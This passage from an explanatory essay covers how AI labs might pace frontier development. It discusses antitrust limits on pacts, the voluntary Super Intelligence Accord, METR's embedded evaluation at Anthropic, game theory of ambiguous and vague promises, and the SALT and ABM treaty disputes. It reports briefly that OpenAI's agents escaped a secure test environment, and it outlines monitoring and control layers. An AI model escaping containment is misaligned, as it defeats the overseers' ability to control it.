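With a contract, A would not have to race. The labs could set a limit, appoint an arbitrator and fix damages at 24 units. In the United States, though, the contract might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of competitors who agree to restrict output. A concern for safety may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence and held that judges may not ask whether competition itself is good or bad.

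The labs already face a lawsuit of this kind. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, plaintiffs in California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of an illegal agreement to slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers, who would get less for their money. According to the writer Amee Vanderpool, the plaintiffs say the coordination began with the employees' statement in July and mostly took place in public on 12 September. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

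An obvious defence is that the September endorsements committed nobody to anything, which is also why a rival shouldn't rely on them. Agreed terms and penalties would have made the labs' promises more credible, but would also have strengthened the plaintiffs' case. In Schelling's terms, this is the wrong way round, because the labs can be sued for making a joint promise but not for breaking it.

Amodei warned in his September essay that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, ABC News reported. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, revealed that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks. According to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate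 on AI safety*, Lehane compared this to the aviation industry, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades.

Amodei and Altman can both be right. Competitors are generally freer to share safety information and develop technical standards than to restrict output, and any lab may slow down on its own. An agreement among labs to limit training, with penalties for exceeding the limit, is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption, but it wouldn't cover such an agreement. Kitson describes it as a limited exemption for sharing data about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage.

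Critics of the labs oppose giving them a broader exemption. Hanley and Rao call the request for one a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, accused the companies of wanting a "cartel-like policy", though he also called coordinated safety efforts a very hard problem (*AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, Information Age, 2026).

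Developers outside the leading group have a particular reason to worry about a joint pause, because it preserves everyone's position in the market, which suits the companies in front. Cohere, a smaller company, raises the issue in the title of its post *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* The leaders could also set the limit just above their own best models, or require audits that only a very large company can afford. This is a good reason not to let them write the terms by themselves, though it doesn't make a pause less useful against catastrophe.

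Some companies may not want to join a pact. In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) wrote on 17 September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta certainly did not want to join one. The title refers to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that agree on limits to their production. If a large developer stayed outside, the others would lose more by pausing together, and B could then come to prefer a race.

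### Promises without a penalty

Twelve days later Zuckerberg did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which suggests how little it restricts anyone. The other signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

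1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

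The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. It doesn't set a pace either, so a company could move as fast as it liked even with all four layers in place.

The four layers may increase the chance that someone notices a breach, but they don't attach a fine to it. Any penalty has to come from embarrassment, or from directors, staff and customers who care. The signatories and the White House disagree about how much the signatories have settled. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu.

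Two labs have given up training time, a greater sacrifice than signing a document. In late September, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a secure test environment again and that it was pausing training for a second time, according to a headline in Fortune. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, disclosed the delay on 30 November and said no security incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

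Neither pause shows that the lab would keep a promise to a rival. OpenAI had to repair its test environment anyway, and a company whose agents keep breaking out has selfish reasons to stop. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because no accident forced it, but outsiders can't easily measure it. They may learn when a training run began, but only people with access to Anthropic's plans know when it would otherwise have begun.

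Anthropic's delay also resembles Lab A's unconditional pause. It is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about the danger. But a less worried rival may also conclude from it that it can get some restraint from Anthropic without giving anything in return.

Money complicates both companies' promises. Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November. A listed company can be sued for misleading investors about something important, so it is now riskier for Anthropic to make false claims about past delays. But those investors may also object to future delays that reduce its revenue.

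### Clauses that let a lab follow its rivals

Some labs have written their rivals' conduct into their own safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework says that one developer's security measures are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

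Anthropic had promised not to train models beyond a certain level unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new version, a delay depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan said at the time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were rushing ahead.

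These clauses make a promise easier to keep, because a lab doesn't have to stay behind while a rival gains from ignoring the danger. They also provide a form of retaliation. Two labs that both put D at 0.05 could use matching clauses to support the pause described earlier, since each would know that breaking its promise would release the other.

If a lab can drop its promise when a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, the least careful company may end up setting the standard for everyone. Suppose a lab has five rivals, and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing such a system in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 41%. The lab that wants out of its promise also judges whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, and it may see too little of them to judge fairly. An outside observer could make that decision more credibly if the labs gave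 it enough access.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Amodei regards embedding evaluators in labs as the step that makes a pacing promise verifiable. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors are backed by a regulator's legal powers, whereas an AI evaluator works at a lab by the lab's invitation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

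METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough test of this kind of access so far. METR began work a month before Amodei's promise, and it was measuring how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, not whether the company had kept to a limit. But a rival relying on a promise to slow down would need much the same information.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks, between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) shows that the data covered pretraining, later training,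 computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and included forecasts of a future model's results.

This was more than METR had expected, but METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026), METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

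Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

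Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to say where redactions mattered. It acknowledged that readers had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

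Anthropic's reason is serious, because details of how a lab speeds up its research could help its rivals speed up too, which would defeat the purpose of pacing. But those rivals also most need to check the promise, so they will usually get a verdict without the evidence behind it.

A verdict alone can be enough if the labs trust the evaluator. In the assurance game, a lab pauses only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts at 50%, and an evaluator then reports finding no breach. If the evaluator never raises false alarms and would catch half of all breaches, the lab's confidence rises to 67%, which is still too low. It reaches 75% only if the evaluator would catch at least two-thirds of breaches. The lab also has to believe that the evaluator would report a breach even if that meant losing its access.

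METR's record on that last point is good. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been passed.

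The disagreement is partly about a very small difference. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. If a promise to pause took effect at exactly 2, an honest lab and an honest evaluator could read the same figures and disagree about whether it applied.

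### Legislation or self-policing

Evaluators can make a breach more likely to be discovered, but someone else has to impose the consequences. Amodei has long argued that market forces can supply some of them, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes in his November essay, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If B would lose enough staff and customers by breaking a promise to outweigh 9.5 units, it would keep its word without a law.

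The evidence for this is mainly Amodei's own experience, and it probably applies best to practices that are easy to copy. A rival would more readily publish a safety report to win over a recruit than give up six weeks of training. Amodei doesn't think the Race to the Top is sufficient. In his essay, he proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human guidance), and pacing. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day waiting period before using certain new models in its own research.

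A statute has several advantages over a pact. Legislators can set the penalty above 12 units, so that it binds companies whatever their leaders believe about the danger. The law also applies to companies that would never have signed a pact, and a lab that slows down to obey it isn't conspiring with its competitors. Congress can also demand documents. Mowshowitz supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic, which could give the full METR report to people with legal powers without giving it to rival labs. Anthony Aguirre had already argued in June, in Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

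One argument for self-policing is speed. The Accord took effect as soon as six people signed it, while Kitson thought in September that Congress was unlikely to regulate AI before the end of the year. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard when the technology changes, while a legal limit may be out of date within months. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered another voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways, though he thought it left important questions open. Trump prefers that AI firms police themselves, and American law can't directly restrain a developer in China.

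Much of this dispute depends on whether the labs resemble A or B. If they all resemble A, they will slow down without a statute, and a badly written one could do more harm than good. If even one resembles B, a voluntary pact will fail to restrain the company that most needs restraining. Nobody outside the labs can be sure which kind they are, because both A and B would have signed the Accord. That uncertainty favours legislation, because a penalty would do little harm to a lab like A even if it proved unnecessary, but a lab like B would be free to race without one.

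But whether a penalty deters also depends on what can be proved in court. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, and a law limiting it would have to define the term. If B thought it had a 50% chance of getting caught and, if caught, a 50% chance of persuading a judge that the law's wording didn't cover what it had done, the fine needed to deter it would double from 19 units to 38.

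## When the same words mean different things

B's chance of persuading a judge depends on how the labs worded its promise. The wording can fail because the labs attach different meanings to the same word (*ambiguity*), because they share a word whose meaning has no sharp boundary (*vagueness*), or because one lab has never thought of something the other could do, which economists call *unawareness*. The labs can fix ambiguity by agreeing on a definition and vagueness by setting a numerical limit, but unawareness is harder to fix because a lab can't define something it hasn't thought of.

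### Two meanings of "pause"

Suppose Lab A uses "pause" to mean not starting any large training runs, and Lab B uses it to mean not releasing any new models. Both labs announce on the same morning, "We will pause for six months if our rival does." A then releases a model it finished training the month before, while B releases nothing but starts its largest training run yet.

| | Starts a large training run | Releases a new model | Has it paused, as A uses the word? | Has it paused, as B uses the word? |
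|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lab B | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The promises match word for word, and each lab has kept its own as it understood it, yet each can honestly accuse the other of cheating. If the danger comes from training, A is in the position it made the bargain to avoid, getting −25 instead of the −2 it expected. A fine of 24 units would not have helped, because B didn't think it was breaking its promise and so never expected to pay.

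Trusting a rival's honesty is therefore not enough. A lab might be 90% sure that its rival will keep a promise to pause and 80% sure that they both mean the same thing by "pause". If those doubts are independent, the lab is only 72% sure of getting the pause it wants. That is less than the 75% it needs in the assurance game, so it does not pause.

Aumann's theorem assumes a shared language. *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors* (Halpern and Kets, 2014) drops that assumption. In its model, people use the same sentences, but each person has their own rule for which states of the world make a sentence true. Halpern and Kets had already shown in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) that such people can agree to disagree even when only one state is possible, so that they have the same prior and no private information. In their example, a sentence is true in that state as Ann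 reads it and false as Bob reads it. Both of them know all this, so it is common knowledge that Ann is certain the sentence is true and Bob is certain it is false.

The same thing can happen with ordinary probabilities. Suppose A and B forecast what a third developer will do next year. Both give a 20% chance that it will train a large model and release one, 50% that it will only train, 10% that it will only release, and 20% that it will do neither. But A puts the chance that the developer will "pause" at 30% and B puts it at 70%, because A uses the word to mean not training and B uses it to mean not releasing.

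Halpern and Kets also prove a limit on this effect. If people share a prior and read a sentence differently only in states whose total probability is ε, their commonly believed probabilities for it can't differ by more than ε. The labs here read "pause" differently in 60% of cases, so a gap of 40 points is possible. If they read it differently in only 2% of cases, the gap could never exceed two points, so the labs don't need identical definitions.

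If the parties realise that they use the same words differently, they can translate. If they don't, Ann thinks it is common knowledge that the sentence is true, and Bob thinks it is common knowledge that it is false. Halpern and Kets remark that this seems "a rather common situation". Each of the four lab heads who endorsed a slower pace on 12 September could have believed that the others meant the same thing by it as he did.

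People can also disagree about a clear question when their evidence is ambiguous. In the 2014 paper, a car's colour has a wavelength of 400, 403 or 405 nanometres, each equally likely. Ann uses "burgundy" for the first two and Bob uses it for the last two. The true wavelength is 403, so both see a burgundy car. Ann is now certain that the wavelength is below 404, while Bob thinks there is a one-half chance that it is.

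Ann and Bob each doubt whether the other saw burgundy, but they could disagree even without that doubt. In another of Halpern and Kets's examples, a central bank announces that the economy is "burgeoning", and everyone hears the announcement and knows that everyone else has heard it. Ann and Bob both trust the bank, but they disagree about which conditions it would describe with that word, so they draw different conclusions and could bet against each other. Several labs could likewise draw different conclusions from an evaluator's report of "no serious incident", even if they all received it at once.

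### Is this only a difference in priors?

Any disagreement that comes from ambiguity can be re-described as a difference in priors. Halpern and Kets do this by making a copy of every state for each person. In Ann's copies, sentences have the meanings Ann gives them, and she assigns probability only to those copies. Bob's copies work the same way for him. Everybody now reads every sentence the same way, and the disagreement is a difference in the probabilities they assign.

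Different meanings cannot explain every disagreement that different priors can. Suppose labs A and B have no private information, and A puts the probability that a third developer has passed some limit at two thirds, while B puts it at three quarters. The developer knows the answer, and both labs are certain that it has passed the limit if and only if it believes it has. In the model, a statement about what the developer believes means the same to everyone, because only the developer's own reading counts. A and B are therefore giving different probabilities to the same unambiguous event. With a common prior and no private information, their probabilities would be equal, so their priors must differ.

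This helps the labs find out whether they disagree about meanings or about probabilities. A and B disagreed about whether the third developer would pause, but they agree when asked about training and releases separately. If they replace every disputed word in D with events that both could recognise, share their evidence, and still say 0.30 and 0.05, better definitions won't resolve the disagreement. Halpern and Kets regard the narrower reach of their theory as a merit. Morris had argued that economists should assume different priors only when they can imagine what caused the difference, and ambiguity is one such cause.

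### How a word gains and loses its meaning

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how signals get their meaning. One of his examples is the code that Paul Revere arranged with the sexton of a Boston church in 1775: one lantern if the British came by land, two if they came by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well. Each man followed this one because he expected the other to. People can also arrive at such a code without discussing it, because once a signal has gone with a situation a few times, each side has reason to expect the same next time.

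The code worked because the sexton and Revere wanted the same thing. A lab that gains when its rivals think it has paused will be tempted to say so when it hasn't, and each false claim makes the word less convincing from any lab. By the arithmetic used for the signatures on the employees' letter, "we are pausing" stops persuading an undecided rival once more than a third of the labs that aren't pausing say it too.

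*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) shows how messages can become less precise without becoming empty. In its model, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and the receiver initially thinks every value is equally likely. The sender sends a message, which doesn't itself affect either one's payoff, and the receiver then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action and what they want.

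The sender can't credibly report the exact number, because the receiver knows the sender would like to overstate it. But the sender can credibly name one of several ranges, if the ranges are wide enough that moving up a range would overshoot what the sender wants. The maximum number of ranges is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. That is three when b is 0.05. Once b reaches 0.25, only one range is possible, so the message is worthless.

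Suppose the number represents how dangerous a model is, and the receiver is a regulator who wants to match its caution to the danger. A worried lab wants slightly more caution than the regulator does, and a relaxed lab wants slightly less, with a difference of 0.05 in each case.

| Word | Range when the worried lab uses it | Range when the relaxed lab uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0 to 0.53 |
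| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.87 to 1 |

For a model at 0.5, the worried lab reports "high" and the relaxed lab reports "low". The regulator understands both reports because it knows what each lab wants. A newspaper reader who saw them side by side would conclude that the labs had measured different things. Conflicting interests can create the ambiguity that Halpern and Kets describe.

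Even people with the same interests can misread each other if they don't know which words the other can use. Blume and Board (2009), in *Language Barriers*, separate a message's *indicative* meaning, the situations in which people send it, from its *imperative* meaning, the action it brings about. Uncertainty about a speaker's vocabulary makes the two meanings differ. The published version, *Language Barriers* (2013), finds that people with common interests can generally still communicate, but sometimes very badly, even when it is common knowledge that each has an adequate vocabulary. They also do best when their messages mix facts about the world with facts about the speaker's command of the language.

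Legal risk may limit the words AI labs can use. The antitrust suit filed in September gives a lab's lawyers a reason to forbid exact language about shared limits. Suppose that stopping, slowing down and carrying on are equally likely plans, and that half of the labs are free to name their plan, while lawyers at the other half allow only "we support a slower pace" or silence. A free lab uses that phrase only if it plans to slow down, but a cautious lab under restrictions uses it whether it plans to slow down or to stop. A rival that hears the phrase can't tell which kind of lab is speaking, so it should put the chance of a full stop at one third. If every lab were free to speak, that chance would be zero.

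Communication can also suffer when people are unsure what others know about the language. Blume (2018), in *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games*, shows that two people who both know they have enough words may still be unable to communicate efficiently, because each is unsure what the other knows about the available words. A vocabulary much larger than they need solves the problem.

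### Vague words

A word can have the same meaning for everyone and still have no clear boundary. If a training run is large, a run that uses one computer operation fewer is surely large too. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that even the smallest run in the world is large. Philosophers call this the *sorites paradox*, from the Greek word for a heap. A commitment can also say little without being vague. "No training run costing more than $1 billion" leaves out a great deal, but it covers a definite set of runs.

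The economist Barton Lipman has been asking since 1999 why people tolerate vague words. The full abstract of Lipman (2025), *Why is Language Vague?*, is "I don't know." His argument concerns a speaker and a listener who want the same outcome. A speaker who uses a word vaguely applies it to a borderline case only some of the time. The expected payoff is then an average of the payoffs from the fixed rules the speaker is mixing, so at least one of those rules, each with a sharp boundary, must do at least as well.

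In his example, you have to pick up Mr X, a stranger, from an airport, and a friend who knows his height can send you one of two words. You can see who is taller than whom but can't measure anyone. The best code uses one word for heights below the population median and the other for heights above it, and you approach the shortest or tallest person accordingly. With two other people waiting and all heights equally likely, you find Mr X 58% of the time. Under another stable code, where one word means medium height and the other means very tall or very short, you find him about 43% of the time.

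Lipman rejects the obvious defences of vagueness, at least within standard models. If the speaker can't measure height exactly, the best code still has sharp boundaries, but they lie between the speaker's states of belief. If "tall" has to mean one thing for a baby and another for a basketball player, each context can have its own cut-off. He grants that people find precise language harder to use and concludes that the models describe people badly. *Explaining vague language* (2024) argues that his result doesn't conflict with a Bayesian account in which a vague word can be strictly more informative than a precise one. A lab that expects its pause to last six months, but isn't sure, may convey more by saying "about six months" than by saying "between three and nine months".

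Lipman's theorem doesn't cover rival labs, because it assumes common interests. He excludes differing interests because a speaker with different aims may want to hide something. Lab B might prefer "we will slow down appropriately" for that reason, and Lab A can't tell whether B is hiding something or is honestly uncertain.

There are also legitimate reasons to leave a term open. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi, in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (2002), start from the fact that every clause costs something to write. A contract can reduce that cost by letting a party choose what to do, or by imposing the same duty in all circumstances. Suppose negotiating whether retraining an old model counts as a large run would cost the labs one unit, and a dispute about it would cost ten. If they think the chance of a dispute is 5%, the clause would save them half a unit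 on average, which is less than it costs to write. If they think the chance is 20%, it would save two units on average and be worth writing.

Oliver Hart and John Moore add a psychological problem in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), which assumes that people judge what they get against what the contract might have given them. A loose contract adapts to events, but each side tends to feel entitled to the best outcome the wording allows, and a side that feels cheated does the minimum in return. A tight contract prevents these quarrels but may require something that no longer makes sense. Such quarrels would be a serious problem for labs under a loosely worded pause agreement, since each would judge its rival's conduct by the strictest reading and its own by the most generous.

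Vague terms can also give a party a way to retaliate. Halpern and Kets mention work by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston (1998) on how parties can benefit from leaving some obligations ambiguous. If no court can verify part of what B does, A may want to keep some freedom to respond. For example, if A had promised to share "relevant" safety research, it could share less if it suspected B of a breach that no auditor could prove. A precise list of research to share would remove that option.

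### What one side has not thought of

Vague and ambiguous words concern things that both parties can imagine, but a party can also be unaware of something. Meier and Schipper define unawareness as a "lack of conception", as distinct from a lack of information. It also differs from giving an event zero probability. A lab that is certain its rival has no secret data centre has considered the possibility and can mention it in a contract, whereas a lab that has never thought of some method of improving models has not assigned it any probability, even zero.

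Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, show that this allows trades that a common prior would normally rule out. In their example, a firm for sale is worth $100 million if nothing unusual happens. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would lower its value, and the buyer has thought of a possible innovation that would raise it. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. At a price of $100 million, both are eager to trade, and each supposes that the other has nothing unusual in mind and is merely indifferent.

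Their theorem sets a limit on this. Both parties can strictly prefer to trade, and it can be common certainty that both are willing, but it can't be common certainty that both strictly prefer it. In the example, each side would be puzzled to learn that the other strictly prefers to trade, because it can't think of a reason for that preference. Aumann's theorem also holds in a similar generalised form.

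Suppose B realises that thousands of copies of a finished model, working together, could improve it without another large training run, and knows that A hasn't thought of this. B could promise not to start a large run and ask for very little in return. A would think this was a good deal and wouldn't ask for a clause about finished models. B would have no reason to propose one, because naming the method would draw A's attention to it. B can expect to keep its promise exactly and still do what A wanted to prevent, unlike a lab that asks for little because it plans to break its promise.

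### "Heavy" missiles

Two agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972 had gaps of these kinds. The *SALT I Interim Agreement* limited long-range missiles for five years. In Article II, each side agreed not to convert launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the agreement never defined "heavy".

The negotiators knew this. On the day of signature, the American delegation recorded its regret that the Soviets would not accept a common definition, and said the United States would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service on either side. The Americans handled mobile launchers similarly. They withdrew their proposal for an explicit ban to conclude the agreement, but declared that they would consider deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

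The Soviet Union soon began to install a new missile, the SS-19, in silos built for the much smaller SS-11. The SS-19 was heavy under the American statement, which Moscow had never accepted. Washington raised the matter in 1975 but could not show that the Soviets had broken the agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued in 1978 that such gaps were deliberate and reflected Soviet strategic interests. That is plausible, and it fits Crawford and Sobel's account of why rivals keep their language imprecise. But the Americans also knew about the gap, and signed because they preferred an agreement with a gap to no agreement.

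When both sides wanted a clear limit, they came much closer to agreeing on one. They had agreed not to "significantly" enlarge their silos, and the American ambassador proposed reading this as a limit of 10–15% of the existing dimensions. His Soviet counterpart confirmed that he read it the same way. Even this left room for argument, because making a silo 15% deeper adds 15% to its volume, while making it 15% larger in every dimension adds 52%.

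The two governments settled both points in the SALT II treaty of 1979, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. It limited the growth of a silo's volume to 32%. It defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw weight (roughly, payload) than the heaviest light missile already deployed, the SS-19. The Americans got the definition they had wanted seven years earlier, but it let the Soviets keep the SS-19 as a light missile. The Senate never ratified the treaty. Both governments said they would respect its limits, but President Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

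The American statement of 1972 resembles a lab's announcement of how it interprets its rival's promise. The rival learns how the lab will react to certain conduct, which may be useful, but the rival hasn't promised anything more than before.

### "Other physical principles"

The second agreement was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against incoming missiles. Its negotiators knew that someone might invent defences they couldn't yet describe. In Agreed Statement D, they provided that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, the two sides would discuss specific limits in a joint commission, according to NTI's summary. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of any ABM system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The text left unclear whether this ban also covered the future systems.

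This mattered little until Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on lasers and other new defences, many of them in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted research, testing and development involving new physical concepts, and that "only deployment is foreclosed". Until then the administration had told Congress and its allies the opposite.

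The next day, Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, told McFarlane in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that the legal position was ambiguous. Both governments accepted that the word "create" in Statement D could include research, development and testing. One group of lawyers held that the treaty as a whole still confined such work to fixed, land-based systems. Another replied that neither the wording nor the negotiating record required this. The administration was now claiming a freedom that, according to the record, American negotiators had tried to remove in 1972. They had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, but the Soviets had resisted and reluctantly accepted only the limit on deployment.

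Supporters of the new reading had a serious textual argument. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) contends that if the treaty's ordinary articles already covered future systems, Statement D would be unnecessary. Defenders of the older reading answered that Statement D was still needed because it stopped either side from deploying new kinds of fixed, land-based systems, which Article V did not ban.

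Nitze's main objection was practical. The United States was accusing the Soviets of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and that charge depended on reading another agreed statement, on large radars, in the light of the whole treaty. Read alone, it favoured the Soviets. If the United States insisted on reading Statement D in isolation, the Soviets could do the same with the statement on radars. Nitze also saw no sense in quarrelling with Congress and the allies over a freedom that the planned research programme didn't need.

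Reagan largely followed this advice. In a directive of 11 October 1985, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*, he called the broader interpretation "fully justified" but kept SDI within the restrictive one, while leaving himself free to reconsider. A year later, the dispute over the treaty's meaning was behind the failure of the Reykjavik summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. The Soviets had also changed sides. A memorandum in the State Department's *Editorial Note* describes them as arguing that Statement D only prohibited deployment and could not authorise anyone to create the new systems.

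Congress did more than the treaty's wording to hold the administration to the older reading. Senator Sam Nunn examined the negotiating record in 1987 and rejected the new reading. Congress then refused to fund tests that the older reading forbade. The Soviets conceded in 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty. The Clinton administration formally returned to the older reading in 1993.

American and Russian negotiators later used numbers to settle a related dispute about which defences against shorter-range missiles the treaty restricted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, their agreements would have exempted systems whose interceptors flew slower than 3 kilometres a second, as long as neither side tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres.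 Each country would still have judged its own compliance for faster interceptors. The agreements never came into force, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

The negotiators of 1972 could not define weapons that nobody had invented, so they sensibly promised to talk when such weapons appeared. But they did not state clearly what each side could do before those talks produced an answer, and the two governments argued about this for years. Labs that promise to consult each other about unforeseen training methods would need a rule for what each may do until the consultation produces an answer.

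## Finding a common measure of capability

The SALT II negotiators could limit missile silo growth to 32% because both governments measured volume the same way. AI labs have no agreed unit of capability. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about whether pretraining loss could become one.

### What loss measures

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the model until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. To measure its loss, a tester takes N tokens of text that the model has never seen and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each one before seeing it:

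loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both measures. Loss is measured in *nats* per token because the formula uses natural logarithms. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

A good predictor is also a good compressor, since a program that can guess most of a text needs to store very little of it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from this equivalence and argues that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of text.

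Labs then put the pretrained model through *reinforcement learning* (RL), which rewards it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as a helpful assistant. Loss doesn't depend on this second stage, as Kaplan points out, and most of the argument between the two labs follows from that.

### OpenAI's proposal

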